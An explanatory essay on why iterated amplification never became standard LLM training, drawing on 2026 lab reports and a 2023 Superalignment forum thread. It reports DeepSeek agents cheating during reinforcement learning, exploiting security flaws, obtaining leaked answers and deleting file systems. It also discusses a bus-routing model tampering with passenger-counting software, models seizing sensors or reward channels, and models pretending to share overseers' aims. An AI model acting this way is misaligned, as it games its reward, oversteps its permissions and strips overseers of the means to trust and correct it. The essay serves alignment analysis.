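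A model can also be amplified without any training. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempt each of a set of real software problems eight times. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0%, and a system that criticized and compared the attempts picked a correct one for 76.4%. The system was worse at recognizing good attempts when it had access to less of the surrounding code. More attempts are of little use if the overseer can't tell which ones are good, and without distillation the model is no better at the next problem.

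The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main cases, with the 2018 experiments for comparison:

| Work | Who splits the task? | Is there an outside check? | Does the model train on the combined answers? | Do the developers repeat this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 experiments | A hand-written program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Book summaries | A program | No, people judge each step | Only one step at a time, never from book to summary | Yes, over several rounds |
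| LADDER | The model, into easier variants | Yes, a numerical test | No, nobody combines the answers | No, the model writes the variants once, before training |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A large general-purpose model | Yes, Lean | Yes | Partly, the small prover improves in rounds and the combined proofs go into a later stage |
| Deep Cogito | Nobody, as far as the company describes | Unclear for open-ended tasks | It trains on the results of longer reasoning | Yes, but the number of rounds is unknown |
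| Recursive language models | The model | In some of the training | No, the model learns how to split | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | The model | Yes, a score for the final result | No, the main model learns to delegate | No, the subagents don't learn |

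## Why is it not a standard way to train large language models?

No leading AI laboratory has said that it trains its main models by the original procedure, in which a person splits the questions and the model trains on the combined answers. Laboratories do use parts of the procedure, such as having models divide up tasks, check one another's work and, in some cases, learn from other models' outputs.

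The most detailed reports of 2026 come from Chinese companies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for different fields, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The final stage is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and is trained to choose each word more as a teacher would. This resembles the distillation half of a round of iterated amplification, but the teacher isn't an overseer working with copies of the student. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used the same three methods and says it deliberately introduced no new training algorithms. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2.5* to delegate, but did so by scoring the finished task.

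American companies publish less. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions fine-tuning toward the values in a document called Claude's constitution and having crowd workers choose between outputs, which is too little detail to confirm or rule out amplification. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training methods of two other Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as undisclosed. A laboratory could be using the full method privately, though nothing in these reports points to it.

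The table ranks six possible reasons by how good the evidence is that each one affected what developers did:

| Possible reason | Evidence that it mattered | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Early models were too weak | Two people who led such work at OpenAI said so | Much less than it did |
| Cheaper training signals worked well | One developer credits them with nearly all its recent gains, but doesn't compare them with amplification | Yes, where a program can check the result |
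| Models can split tasks in use, without retraining | Companies do this, but none says it replaced training | Yes, but distillation would still save money |
| People's time and broad question sets cost too much | Researchers report the difficulty, but no company gives it as its reason | Partly, since models can now write many of the questions |
| Theoretical objections put researchers off | Researchers disagree about whether they did | Unclear |
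| Supervising the process costs capability | An argument without measurements | Probably more than in 2023 |

Only the weakness of early models is a documented cause. Developers are well documented to use training signals that are easier to obtain and to split up tasks when a model is in use, but the effect of these practices on amplification is an inference. The last three reasons are conjecture about what motivated developers, even where the difficulty is real.

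### What OpenAI's researchers said in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligent systems. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

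In a forum thread about the announcement, *linkpost introducing superalignment*, Dai asked why interest in iterated amplification and debate seemed to have faded outside OpenAI. Leike and Christiano answered, and the blogger thezvi quotes their replies at length in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

Leike's best guess was that language models hadn't been good enough "to do much beyond critique-writing". OpenAI had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4. People also weren't very interested in running more experiments on toy tasks or with humans alone. Christiano's main regret was working on decomposition with GPT-3, which he called "premature".

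These remarks are short and made in hindsight, but they come from the people who had tried the method. They are also consistent with the problems that GPT-3's short memory caused with the book summaries.

Models are probably no longer too weak in this sense. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of up to a million tokens, about 500 times GPT-3's limit. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. A model that can do a day's programming can presumably answer a question about interest rates or the capacity of a bus route.

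Companies would choose verifiable rewards over amplification even if both methods worked, as long as verifiable rewards were easier to use. Their choice shows that verifiable rewards produced good results, but it doesn't show, as some people infer, that models still reason too poorly for amplification.

The early weakness of models may still have had a lasting effect, because by the time they could answer subquestions reliably, companies had another way to improve them.

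### Cheaper signals

Among the 2026 reports, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* comes closest to explaining why iterated amplification isn't standard. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to the scale, variety and checkability of its training tasks and environments, and concludes that improving these is, for now, far more worthwhile than inventing new algorithms. That argument doesn't mention iterated amplification by name, but it applies to new algorithms of this kind.

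Much of the work consists of turning real projects into tasks with automatic checks. For programming, DeepSeek starts from sessions in which people used its coding agents and from popular public code, and gives the construction to a team of agents:

1. One agent decides whether a project can run in isolation and whether a program can verify the result. If so, it picks a starting point, designs several changes to make, and lists what the tests should check.
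2. Another sets up the project, writes the task description and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to cheat.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and it goes through the checks again.

DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and correct. This resembles iterated amplification because several copies of a model divide up a job that one of them might do badly, and later training uses what they produce. But the copies produce a task and a test for it, whereas an amplified system produces an answer. DeepSeek can then use the test to grade as many attempts as it can afford to run. It ran millions of isolated test environments at once, more than any workforce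 of human overseers could have kept up with.

The pipeline is limited by step 1, where an agent drops any project that a program can't verify, such as a comparison of transit designs. The pipeline makes many more tasks gradeable, but it starts from those that could already be graded, and iterated amplification was meant for tasks that couldn't be.

For those, companies have cheaper signals than a tree of questions. Anthropic pays people to choose between outputs. Moonshot uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that scores answers. DeepSeek asks employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their ordinary work and send back their complaints. It then builds imitations of the business software involved so that the model can practise the tasks it failed at. These signals cover a lot of what customers pay for, though they don't show whether a long-term plan is good.

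Models trained on such signals have also learned to split problems, which removes one reason to collect examples of people doing it. Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5 tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not include instructions to split the tasks. During training, the model's accuracy and its use of parallel agents both increased.

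Moonshot did encourage this with its early bonus for using subagents, but nobody supplied a demonstration of how to divide a particular task.

Other companies may also train their models this way, but there is little public evidence of it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, found only one industrial system, Kimi K2.5, whose developer openly describes using reinforcement learning to train the model that hands out the work. OpenAI's Codex also runs software agents in parallel, but the survey reports no published training objective for doing so.

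### Splitting without retraining

If a model can split up a task and combine the answers while responding to a customer, a company may see no need to train it on the results. The customer benefits immediately, and the next model will probably be better even without that training.

Distillation saves computation if the model answers enough questions, though. Suppose an amplified answer takes ten times as much computation as a direct one, and distillation takes as much as nine million direct answers. Each question then saves nine direct answers' worth of computation, so distillation breaks even after a million questions, which a popular chatbot gets in much less than a day.

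Companies clearly understand this, because they distil in other ways. They also train models to reach the same answers with less reasoning. DeepSeek lets users set an effort level b from 1 to 100, and during reinforcement learning it subtracts a penalty for long reasoning, up to a fixed maximum:

penalty = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ) × (reasoning tokens used / reference length)

Here k₀ sets the overall strength of the penalty, b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, and τ controls how fast the penalty falls as effort rises. Raising the effort level b by τ cuts the penalty to about 37% of its previous value. When two solutions at the same effort level are both correct, the shorter one earns more, so the model learns to reach the same answers more quickly. Distillation is partly meant to do this, and here a program confirms that the quick answer is still right.

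So splitting in use can't be the whole explanation. Companies may also lack a reason to trust the combined answers as training labels. A customer can throw away a bad report from a team of agents, but a model trained on that report may repeat its mistakes to everyone. If the company has a test to filter the reports, it already has a verifiable reward, and if not, it has to rely on the overseer. No company has published this as its reasoning, but it would explain why they distil from specialists and successful attempts rather than from unchecked trees of questions.

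### The cost of people's time

The most demanding of the five tasks in 2018 took 24,000 queries to the overseer. A person spending five minutes on each would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Realistic tasks would probably need many more queries, but OpenAI paid for far more than 2,000 hours of human work on its book summaries, so the amount of labour alone probably doesn't stop anyone from using the method.

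The kind of labour is more of a problem. A crowd worker can compare two outputs in a few minutes, but splitting a question about transit finance well requires someone who knows the subject, and Ought's volunteers found this kind of work slow even for film and music reviews. An hour of comparisons therefore yields more training data than an hour of splitting questions, although each comparison contains less information about how to think the problem through.

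Building a suitable set of questions, D, looked like an equally serious obstacle in 2018. DeepSeek had a related problem, since good training tasks had traditionally required a lot of manual effort. It now finds that models are beginning to write their own tasks, though the ability is "far from perfect". A model could plausibly propose subquestions for D in the same way. A few million badly chosen questions would also take up a much smaller share of a large model's capacity now, since V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, roughly 18,000 times as many as the model in the 2018 experiments.

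DeepSeek checks whether a task is sound partly by letting several agents attempt it and looking at how the tests behave. That check doesn't carry over to subquestions, because no test would fail if a model wrote subquestions about a transit plan and left out maintenance.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Process supervision means judging how a model proposes to do something, while outcome supervision means letting it act and judging the result. Iterated amplification is an extreme form of process supervision because answers are judged by how the overseer would build them up, never by their results in the world.

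Suppose a model that plans bus routes has learned from years of travel data that a detour past a hospital attracts many more riders if the bus arrives just after a shift change. A planner judging the proposal on paper would reject it, because the route is slower and has no obvious benefit. If the city ran the route for six months and counted passengers, it would keep the route. But if the model also managed the software that counts passengers, rewarding it for a high count would also reward it for changing the software to report more passengers.

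Christiano described this tension in the 2023 thread. Judging an AI system's proposals limits its capability, because the system will learn things about the consequences of its actions that the overseer doesn't know. Judging outcomes makes a sudden takeover more likely, because the surest way for the system to get a high reward may be to seize the sensors, the reward channel or the computers it runs on. He also warned that if process supervision produces much worse results than judging outcomes, the model evidently understands things its overseers don't, which may raise the risk that it is only pretending to share their aims.

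Christiano read Leike as leaning further toward outcomes. Leike hoped that AI systems could learn to point out every problem they know of in another system's work. The question then is whether a clever system could sneak malicious code past a motivated person with a similarly clever assistant. The writer of one reply in the thread, evidently also Leike, expected Christiano's approach to sacrifice some competitiveness and to need a lot more human time, but thought this tolerable for automated alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. Commercial models do have to compete, which is the best reason to think that these drawbacks kept companies away from the approach.

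thezvi agreed that the cost would be huge unless the supervisor understood as much as the system, but pointed out that people already pay it with one another. Employers give up much of what their most capable staff could do, because the alternative is to let them act without anyone understanding why.

None of them cited a measurement. Christiano thought that in 2023 process-based feedback was still "pretty much competitive in most domains", but that its disadvantage could grow quickly as AI improved. If he was right, that disadvantage can't explain why nobody had adopted the method by then. It may explain more today, since models now know much that their supervisors don't.

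DeepSeek's experience shows the drawback of rewarding outcomes on a small scale. During reinforcement learning, its agents frequently tried to cheat or accidentally crashed their environments. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained leaked answers through the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted essential programs or the whole file system. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each environment could reach and counting a crash as a failed attempt. It kept rewarding outcomes, which suggests it found containment more practical than judging every step, at least for agents that can do so little damage.

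### Did theory put people off?

Dai had suggested in the thread that interest fell because of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can find. The timing fit this explanation, since he thought interest had declined over the previous three years.

Christiano doubted that the problem had played a major part in how most people chose their research. Leike assumed that it had changed many people's minds, but didn't understand why. He had never seen a good reason to think that amplification or debate would work at unlimited scale, and he didn't expect the problem to block tasks like alignment research for a while. His reply is some evidence for Dai's explanation, even though he thought the reaction was a mistake.

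Christiano took the objection more seriously than Leike did. He thought amplification and debate were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the reason. But he saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people, and said most research had run into "more boring practical issues".

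The objection could only have influenced people who knew about it and cared whether the method would still work far beyond human ability. A company that wants a better coding model next quarter has no reason to reject a training method because it might fail on superintelligence. The theoretical objection more plausibly explains why alignment researchers outside the companies moved on.

There are also more ordinary explanations for their silence. Dai wondered whether they had left the subject to OpenAI and DeepMind to work on something more neglected. Leike said that most people working on it didn't post much on the forums where Dai was looking. Christiano thought it made sense to emphasise the subject less outside the laboratories, because work on it benefits a lot from scale.

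### Is it already part of the default approach?

Christiano disagreed that decomposition had been abandoned. He said that at every laboratory it was "a core part of the default approach" to aligning AI systems built with current techniques, and he thought it was becoming more important. On this view, iterated amplification was an early design that later methods replaced while keeping its use of decomposition.

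Since 2023, AI developers have adopted several practices that resemble iterated amplification. Models split tasks, teams of agents build and inspect training data, and companies train models on what slower systems produce. But Christiano proposed iterated amplification as an approach to alignment, and the public reports mostly describe capability. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate because working through long tasks one step at a time was too slow. DeepSeek's inspection agents look for ways to cheat on a task, which matters for alignment, but they do this to protect a test score rather than an overseer's judgment.

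In the same reply, Christiano asked whether alignment researchers needed to work on decomposition or could leave it to the people who make models more capable. He wrote that its core is a way to turn computing power into better intelligence "without compromising alignment", which interests everyone. thezvi replied that anything so important should definitely not be left to the laboratories. Capability researchers' publications suggest that they did work on turning computing power into better intelligence, but it is much less clear that anyone has taken responsibility for preserving alignment in the process.

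Leike's approach, recursive reward modeling, is closely related to iterated amplification and may have better prospects. People train AI systems to help them evaluate the work of other AI systems, then use the better evaluations to train more capable ones. This breaks down the task of judging an answer rather than the task of producing it. Its safety depends on whether a team of weaker agents can catch a stronger agent's faults, which researchers can test by planting faults and seeing whether the team finds them. Christiano noted that the approach's safety doesn't depend on whether HCH would reason well.

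### Weak-to-strong supervision

Another way around the missing training signal is to do without it and try to understand and control how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed this approach alongside using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, a family of methods that includes amplification.

Weak-to-strong supervision relies on this kind of generalisation. A large model may already have learned from its training text how to do a task better than its supervisor can. The supervisor's labels then only have to show the model which of its abilities to use, and mediocre labels may be enough for that, as they were when GPT-2 supervised a much larger model.

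Whether this works depends on the pattern of mistakes. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 pairs of transit designs and picks the worse one 200 times. If the mistakes are scattered, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to pick the better design, and a model that already understands transit may well learn it. If the planner loves trains and all 200 mistakes favour a design with a new railway line, predicting what this planner would say fits every label. A strong model can learn to do that too, and training rewards it for doing so.

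Amplification is supposed to deal with such a planner by splitting the comparison into parts where a love of trains has less influence. This takes more resources, and it fails if the comparison is split badly. Weak-to-strong supervision is much easier for a laboratory to try because it needs only ordinary fine-tuning, with no splitting, no overseer for each label and no special set of questions.

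Companies already depend on generalisation whenever they train a model on tasks with checkable answers and sell it for other purposes. There is some evidence that this can work. After Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5 reinforcement learning on tasks involving images, its scores also rose on three tests that contain only text:

| Text-only test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3% | 86.4% |
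| LongBench v2 | 56.7% | 58.9% |

These are small gains on questions with known answers. Nobody can run the same comparison for a task beyond human scale, because there is no known answer to score the model against. Researchers can only imitate the situation by withholding known answers from a weaker supervisor. thezvi, who was deeply sceptical of the Superalignment plan, wrote that getting a less capable system to align a more capable one would be the first thing to try, but he expected flaws to pass from each system to the next, as in a game of telephone.

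The two routes can be combined. An overseer could use the model's help to label hard questions as far as splitting allows, then rely on the model to generalise to the rest. Leike expected something like this when training a model to do alignment research at about human level. Much of the training would rely on very precise signals from AI-assisted evaluation, and generalisation from easy tasks to hard ones would have to cover some of what those signals missed.
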